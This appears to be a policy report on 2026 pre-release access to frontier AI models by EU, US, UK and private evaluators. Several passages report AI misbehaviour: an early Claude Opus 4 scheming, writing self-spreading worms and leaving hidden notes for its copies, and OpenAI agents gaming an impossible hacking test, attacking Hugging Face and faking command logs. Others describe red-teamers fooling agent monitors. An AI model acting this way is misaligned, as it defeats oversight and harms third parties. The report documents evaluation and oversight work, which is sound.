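By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any model evaluation under Article 92, any formal demand for access to a model, or any fine. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that, in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The legal procedures for going further were in place. The detailed rules on evaluations had been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The AI Office had also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler reports, and opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints.

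Regnier's promise to get Mythos "if needed" therefore remained untested in public. The AI Office's new powers did not get it early access to the next version either. In September, more than a month after the Office's enforcement role began, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, including UK AISI. On this occasion, neither the AI Office's legal powers nor UK AISI's good relationship with the company was enough to secure access.

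The Commission may simply be following its usual order. Virkkunen told ECO that it always starts by requesting information and that investigations can follow. If officials can settle a question from documents, a test would waste their time and the company's. They also have to read the replies before they can show that documents are not enough.

Officials may also be cautious because a demand for access to a model could fail in court or cause a political dispute. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tensions. The Commission risks less by first building a strong case about incidents the companies have already admitted.

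### Do legal powers help or harm candour?

Companies may cooperate with a regulator because it can compel them to. They may also be less open with it than with a tester, because it can use what they disclose against them. The same company may do both, answering every formal question promptly but volunteering nothing else.

The August requests are the best evidence that compulsion works. The duty to publish a training-data summary had applied to new models since August 2025, yet the AI Office was still complaining about large providers in March 2026. Once the office could fine companies for ignoring it, every company that received a request replied. The duty had not changed, so the companies probably replied because they could be fined.

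That prospect may have influenced companies even earlier, though it was at most one cause among several. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA after Regnier's warning and two months before the powers began in August, and OpenAI made its offer in the same period. But OpenAI's offer also gave Anthropic a reason to make its own, and both companies could hope to gain goodwill and customers.

The same two offers give mixed evidence about candour. Anthropic gave Mythos to an agency with no powers over the company, for a purpose that would reveal little about its compliance with the AI Act, as one would expect from a company wary of its regulator. OpenAI, however, made its offer to the Commission itself, so worry about regulators evidently did not stop it from offering them access to a new model, at least for defending networks.

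Bertuzzi's claim that developers prefer UK AISI because it is not a regulator supports the worry about candour more directly. This is a journalist's explanation, and a company is unlikely to say publicly that it avoids regulators. It is plausible, though, because a company that tells UK AISI about a weak safeguard mainly gets help fixing it, while one that tells the AI Office may also be fined.

A company can't safely lie to the AI Office, but it can answer only the questions it is asked. The office therefore needs to know enough to ask good questions, and in the autumn of 2026 it learned of some incidents only because journalists had written about them. Testers who work with a company's engineers every week are more likely to hear about a problem they hadn't thought to ask about. A tester may hear of incidents like those OpenAI disclosed to METR from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol.

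So far, compulsion seems to work better for getting documents about models already on the market, because it reaches companies that would not otherwise reply. Testers without legal powers seem to do better at getting early access to the models themselves. UK AISI has tested several frontier models before release, while the AI Office has not announced any such test. This difference may have little to do with companies being more open with testers that cannot compel them, since UK AISI started testing earlier and the AI Act may not cover models before release at all.

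Four months of enforcement is too short a period to settle the question. The Mythos Preview comparison predates the powers, and the Commission has not yet used the power that would matter most, which is to demand access to a model. The planned proceedings could provide better evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic respond by sending the office only what the law requires, while continuing to show UK AISI their unfinished safeguards, the worry about candour will look much stronger. If the Commission demands a model and gets full access within a few weeks, the case for legal powers will be stronger, at least for models that the public can already use.

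## How the US government decides who else may test American models

The US government has a say in who can use American models, which is probably part of the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States. The government had shown this influence most clearly in June 2026, when it issued a legal order that cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. In September it reportedly got a similar result by making a request.

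### Eighteen days in June

That June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release, according to Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026).

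On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees, access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg News and described by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

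Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Someone had asked the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models could find them too. It also said the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks.

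Administration officials, however, said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge which side was right about the risk.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the US testing centre, which is also part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer suggests a larger role for the centre than Transformer described when it judged that the tests had little influence. Kessler didn't say that the centre had recommended the order, but his answer gives developers reason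 to wonder where their test results go.

Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. The law doesn't require them to review this kind of letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. The Commerce Department could therefore act without the agencies that manage relations with allies.

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The approved organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, he lifted them, and the public regained access to Fable 5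 the next day.

### How using a model can count as an export

When a foreigner typed a question into Fable 5, the model stayed on Anthropic's servers and only the answer left them. The Commerce Department's case for treating this as an export depends on a rule about knowledge.

American export law controls goods and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company in California gives a secret chip design to a Canadian engineer in the next room, the law can treat this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person.

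The Commerce Department's June order treated letting a foreign person use a model as releasing it to them. For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States, which includes UK AISI. The San Francisco office that the institute announced in 2024 would not exempt it from such an order because, as Tech Policy Press points out, a deemed export can take place when the model and the user are both in the United States.

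Lawyers found weaknesses in this theory. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

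The department can reply that an AI model differs from other cloud software because a user can copy some of its abilities. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. But Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which a programmer slowly works out the source code of a finished program. Under export law, giving a foreigner the finished program is not a deemed export, even though the foreigner could reverse engineer it.

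The order was also much broader than one of the rules Lutnick relied on, a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. He required a licence for every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress questioned how the department was using its authority. Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week after that, which may have left the court with little reason to rule.

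The deeper the access a British or European evaluator needs, the stronger the legal case for requiring an American licence. A tester with black-box access receives only the model's answers, so the government's claim to control that access is weak. Model weights are much closer to what export law means by technology, and giving someone access to them is probably a release, according to Harvard Law Review.

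### Allies without access

Because of the order, the EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had just offered to ENISA. Lutnick's later list of approved organisations included no European ones.

The order ended on 30 June, but ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. (An earlier report of restricted access by 7 July may refer to Mythos Preview.) The order therefore can't explain all of the delay, and Anthropic and ENISA may have needed time to agree on terms. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which it did not share with the agency.

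Britain lost less in June because its institute had already finished its pre-release tests. The order would have mattered if the testers had wanted to return to the models, for example to check a repaired safeguard. The minister was asked about the American decision in the Lords, and said only that the government was in touch with Washington and that it was not for her to discuss US export controls.

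In July, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said more directly that the restrictions had shown that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). Ministers had already promised £1.6 billion for British AI companies and hardware, hoping that Britain would make products other countries depend on. That might give Britain something to bargain with, but it would not give UK AISI an American model to test. Neither would the British model that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, has offered to train.

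The US government did not always need an order to limit who could use a model. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Kessler later told Congress that a company might agree to such requests because developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

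### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's power over a company can also damage the relationship that voluntary testing depends on. Anthropic became the first American company to receive the "supply chain risk" label, according to Chatham House, in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The two sides were still in court in early July. On 5 June, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. Some policy experts read the directive as a response to the Anthropic case.

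The Pentagon's action strained relations, but Anthropic kept cooperating with the government and the tests continued. The company renegotiated its testing agreement with the US centre, let the government attack Fable's safeguards, and reportedly lent engineers to help the National Security Agency use Mythos against adversaries. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The Pentagon's action also makes Anthropic's motives harder to judge, because a company in court with one department and under a licensing order from another has good reasons to cooperate, whatever it thinks of the testers.

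### Mythos 5.1 goes only to Americans

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. ITPro reported that the model has relaxed safeguards. The Financial Times later reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had.

Anthropic and UK AISI have both described the restriction on the record. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute did not have access. According to Mint, he also wrote that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and could test a range that represented the industry's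 main advances.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left the institute out, and Bloomberg reported that the company did not tell the institute why either. The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials feared American companies were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration. Anthropic's mention of the US government suggests that Washington was involved, but does not show whether it ordered the restriction, asked for it or was only consulted.

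### The reported request

Politico gave a more specific explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had helped stop the US centre from publishing its assessments that summer.

Politico cited unnamed sources, including a senior administration official who defended the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The White House did not reply to either outlet, and neither company would comment.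 Two sources from different governments make the report credible, but the wording and date of the request are not public.

According to Politico, the request concerned who tests first and did not ban British testing. The order can still matter a lot when testers have only a week or so. If American officials reserve the last weeks before a launch for themselves, the British may get the model only when customers do, and any faults they find will already be in a model the public is using.

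It is also uncertain how much access the institute lost. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects the request with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. His account also relies on Politico's sources. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. According to Business Standard, officials in London played down the report, saying that the two countries were working closely together.

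In January, after Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it is testing. So when the reports of lost access appeared eight months later, there was no official list to check them against.

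The timing embarrassed the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met President Trump in New York on 22 September and spent that week proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thinks the disagreement is about more than one model. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". If he is right, the institute's growing international influence may have made its access less secure.

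### GPT-6 Astra went to the British

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had tested Astra before its release, as De Zoete mentioned in his letter. Washington is unlikely to have overlooked the model, given its capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

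This rules out the simplest explanation of what happened in September, that the US government had barred Britain from testing any model with dangerous hacking skills. It also counts against the idea that American developers had lost confidence in the institute. The institute published an evaluation of Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's report, so its work with OpenAI had not stopped altogether.

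Several explanations fit both cases. The US government may have finished reviewing Astra before OpenAI gave it to the British, in which case OpenAI complied with the policy. Or the request may have reached OpenAI only after the British tests. The unnamed official told Politico that American review first was the policy for "every new frontier model", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates of the reviews.

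The companies' plans for the two models also differed. OpenAI wanted to offer Astra widely, so it had an interest in outside testing from a country where many customers live. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, only to selected Americans. It may simply have treated UK AISI like any other foreign organisation.

Anthropic also had more to fear from the government. Lutnick had threatened it with criminal penalties in June and told it two weeks later that he might tighten the rules again. That might have led Anthropic to keep its model in the United States without being asked. Two models from two companies are too few to tell whether it was being cautious or following government instructions.

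### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Narayan said on the record that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". NDTV Profit quoted him as saying that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access", which avoided admitting that it had lost any.

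Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so testing Argon does not prove that either of those companies had resumed. Narayan did not list the other models or say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

The usual figure for the length of the interruption is 17 days, but this is exactly the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, and the actual length may differ. The US government must have made its request before the first report and may have withdrawn it before the second. For Mythos 5.1, the institute had been without access since at least 1 September.

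| Model | Did UK AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | A British minister and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | No | The institute's director |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The institute's director and the Cabinet Office |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld until US testing was complete | Unnamed sources |
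| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Testing under way by 12 October, before wider release | A British minister |

The Telegraph reported that Narayan lobbied for the reversal, and he had an interest in presenting the result as a British success. American officials may also have finished the reviews they wanted, or decided that British tests were useful to them. Neither government has published a promise that the arrangement will last.

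By December the institute certainly had access to OpenAI's newest models. On 1 December it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network it had built as its hardest test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute tested the models with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do, so it must have had special access. It is unclear whether that access to GPT-6.2 Astra began before the model's release.

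The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the institute planned to run the same test on other companies' models. A result for a new Anthropic model would be a useful sign, since Anthropic is the company that definitely withheld a model. So far, Britain's recovery of access is well documented for OpenAI and Google but uncertain for Anthropic.

### Other countries' institutes

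Britain has had better access than other American allies. In April it was the only government outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to a New York Times report reprinted by The Star and to CEPA, a foreign policy research organisation in Washington. The institutes in Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia therefore did not have it, and none of them had Mythos 5.1 either.

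These facts concern only one company's most restricted models, so the five institutes may still have agreements with developers or have tested other models early. Narayan's claim that Britain alone had access to "almost every" frontier model is also consistent with another country having access to a few. But an agreement is weak evidence of access, as Britain learned from the promises made at Bletchley Park. On the models that worried governments most in 2026, the five institutes were in the same position as a government with no institute.

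Like Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes, the group of English-speaking countries that share much of their secret intelligence with the United States. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to UK AISI but not to Canada or Australia, which suggests that being a government and a close ally is not enough. UK AISI's money and track record probably made the difference.

Other institutes can still learn from Britain. After UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to know more about its work, and she named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). UK AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety.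 Governments can share methods and train each other's staff this way, but they cannot require an American company to provide a model.

Sharing results is harder than sharing methods. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with their counterparts, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. A developer that trusts Britain with details of a weak safeguard may not want ten more governments to have them. The June order would have added a legal obstacle to sharing the models themselves, because Lutnick also required a licence for "re-exports", which are transfers from one foreign country to another.

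Being foreign was enough to lose access to Mythos 5.1, even for government bodies. A British state institute with links to the intelligence services could not use the model, although private American organisations could.

Government status may have been more useful after Britain lost access. A British minister could raise the problem with the White House and the companies' executives, but a private laboratory in London would have had few ways to do the same. If Narayan's account is right, Britain regained access partly through ordinary diplomacy. Canada, Japan and Australia can use diplomacy too, but they would be asking for access they had not had before.

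## What evaluators outside government obtain

Private American organisations were using Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 while UK AISI could not, so a tester evidently doesn't need government backing to get early access to a frontier model. Private testing also predates government testing. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes tests of its systems by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team became METR in December 2023, a month after Britain and the United States founded their institutes.

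If private evaluators usually receive the same models, documents and time as government ones, government status explains little about access. The table covers five releases that had both a government and a private evaluator. A dash means the detail is missing from the table's sources, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

| Model | Evaluator | Version or material received | Reasoning or internal information seen | Time |
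|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | UK AISI and the US centre (public) | Several versions of the filters, before and after release | Design of the safeguards, reports on them, list of prohibited requests | — |
| | Apollo Research (private) | An early version of Opus 4 | — | — |
| | METR (private) | Anthropic's risk report on both models | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff interviews | — |
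| GPT-5 | UK AISI (public) | Prototype safeguards and helpful-only models | Internal rules on biological misuse, reasoning of the monitoring models | From May 2025, with about one meeting a week |
| | METR (private) | The model before release | The model's reasoning | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI (public) | An unreleased version | — | About a week |
| | Apollo Research (private) | An unreleased version | — | About a week |
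| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI (public) | Enough access to find flaws in the safeguards | — | — |
| | METR (private) | Final and "railfree" versions of GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning, incidents from OpenAI's internal use | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | UK AISI (public) | Reportedly nothing until US testing was complete | — | — |
| | METR (private) | The model before release | — | — |

Sonnet 4.5 offers the closest comparison between a government and a non-government evaluator, because UK AISI and Apollo both had an unreleased version for about a week. UK AISI gained no visible time advantage from being a government body.

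METR, a private evaluator, seems to have done better than UK AISI with Opus 5.5. It published a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation on 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic launched the model. Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic to make UK AISI wait. If that is right, the most likely explanation for the difference is nationality, since METR is based in California, and the difference would not show that Anthropic trusted private testers more.

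For the older models, the two kinds of evaluator received different things because they were doing different jobs. UK AISI was trying to get past OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, so it needed prototype safeguards. METR explains in its November 2025 progress report that it wanted to know whether GPT-5, or a model soon after it, might escape human control. For that, it needed to see the model's reasoning. It is hard to say which of them had more access.

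Apollo's work on Opus 4 shows that a private evaluator can also get a model early enough for its advice to matter. Apollo found that an early version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had tested, and advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. The model had tried to write self-spreading worms and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Anthropic included Apollo's notes in its safety report, according to the Bengali news site Bongshomoy, and Anthropic executives said the final model was safe after further changes.

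### Reading what the public cannot

METR has also obtained documents that companies do not publish. In a risk report, a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and the public version often has passages missing. METR (2025) reviewed one such report in October, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model takes harmful actions on its own that contribute to a later disaster.

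For that review, Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a draft internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also answered METR's questions in writing and let METR interview key employees, according to METR's full review. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific passages and again shared a draft of its internal review. METR also assessed the redactions against four criteria, which gave readers who couldn't see the missing passages an outside opinion on Anthropic's decision to remove them. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions.

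In May METR (2026) reviewed a different argument, that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic again shared non-public material. METR published its original review together with an updated one, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also drew on evidence from its March review, including five passages missing from the public version of that earlier report. In October and November METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

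Companies have also let outsiders attack their internal defences. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for serious misbehaviour. The researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) noted that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model has to do much of its planning in writing, so METR judged that current models would find the same attack very hard.

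In October, METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. One employee from each organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. Such exercises give METR some of the internal access it lacks in ordinary pre-deployment tests.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

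The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 led to a different kind of access, to records of the incident. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked as a METR contractor. They arrived that evening. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August.

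OpenAI's agents had been taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised in a store of software packages. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

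The investigators originally had two days on OpenAI's premises. They first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger one. By the end of the third visit, they had spent six days there and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

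To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check could not reveal messages missing from OpenAI's copy of the board, though Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had deleted any. Some agents had also learned to make the record show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, and all those the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

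The investigators also had more material than they could read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do most of the reading. The investigators found that these copies often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically, and could not rule out that the copies had lied. OpenAI raised the limit on the investigators' use of the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, turned off filters that had interfered with the work, and provided about $400,000 of free use.

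OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The investigators could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

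The day before the agreement, METR had published its ideas for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted to know whether particular training runs had rewarded the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. METR thought answering these questions could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI covered neither.

OpenAI also had considerable control over publication. The investigators could always describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It let them publish thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. They stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text said so. Readers can therefore tell roughly where important material is missing, but have to trust the investigators about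 what it contained.

The AI Office was slower to get answers about the same incident. Its formal demand became public on 9 October, more than six weeks after the private investigators published. But the office can ask about events that OpenAI excluded from the investigation.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give them similar access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, these "embedded evaluators" could watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk to employees. They could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

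Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a shared fund or governments.

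On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent. They wrote that an evaluator should not have other significant business with frontier AI companies or accept any reward that depends on its findings. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it could have difficulty meeting the first condition.

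METR's arrangement is closer to what the researchers asked for. By 15 October six of its employees had desks and computers at Anthropic and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes it as the highest of three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.
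- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still demand redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public.
- In the third, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second tier.

Even METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries evaluators who also work for other developers might accidentally reveal details of the architecture, though it says it will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. METR keeps the team separate even from its own researchers on other Anthropic projects.

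Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations over these terms. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what evaluators could not see.

OpenAI had not presented its own plan by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. OpenAI did let outsiders in for the exercise with METR and Redwood, but two people attacking one system for three weeks is much less than the standing presence Altman promised.

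In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that METR received test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that one of these models finished training only in September or October. A private group therefore had confidential results for models that the AI Office might have no legal right to examine until they reached the market.

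METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and that METR admitted the public would have to rely on its judgement more than it should. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

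METR could at least disclose that the cuts had affected its evidence, and its staff were free to draw unwelcome conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

### How an embedded evaluator differs from an inspector

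Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The law gives examiners the right to be there. The bank does not choose them, and the regulator can order the bank to change. Anthropic chose METR and negotiated the terms with it, and has not announced that METR can delay a model or require a fix.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six-person team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Six people with good judgement could still find serious problems, but if they report nothing about some part of the company, that does not mean it is safe.

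On access alone, METR compares well with a state inspector. It obtained close to employee-level access by agreement, except to the architecture. The European Commission can demand employee-level access by law but had not publicly done so by early December.

### Where private evaluators are weaker

Lack of money is less of a problem than one might expect, at least for METR. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, seven times the US centre's annual budget of $10 million, although donors may pay over several years. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for evaluations, but companies give it free access to models, which would be expensive to buy in the quantities it needs. Critics such as David Sacks have also questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

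Depending on a company's goodwill can influence even an evaluator the company doesn't pay. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that METR needs strong working relationships with developers. They worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident. They said this had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

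UK AISI has a similar problem, but ministers can argue its case when it loses access, while METR can complain in public but risks not being invited again.

Private evaluators also lack a state's resources for defending themselves against spies and thieves. In August METR disclosed that, earlier in the year, attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator whose staff work in the leading developers' offices will be a more attractive target than one that tests models remotely. Private evaluators also lack the classified knowledge that makes a government's help hard to replace in fields such as nuclear weapons.

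### Where they may be stronger

METR was on OpenAI's premises within hours of reaching an agreement. A private group needs the company's consent, but it can then move that fast because it doesn't have to consult member states or write a formal decision that will survive in court.

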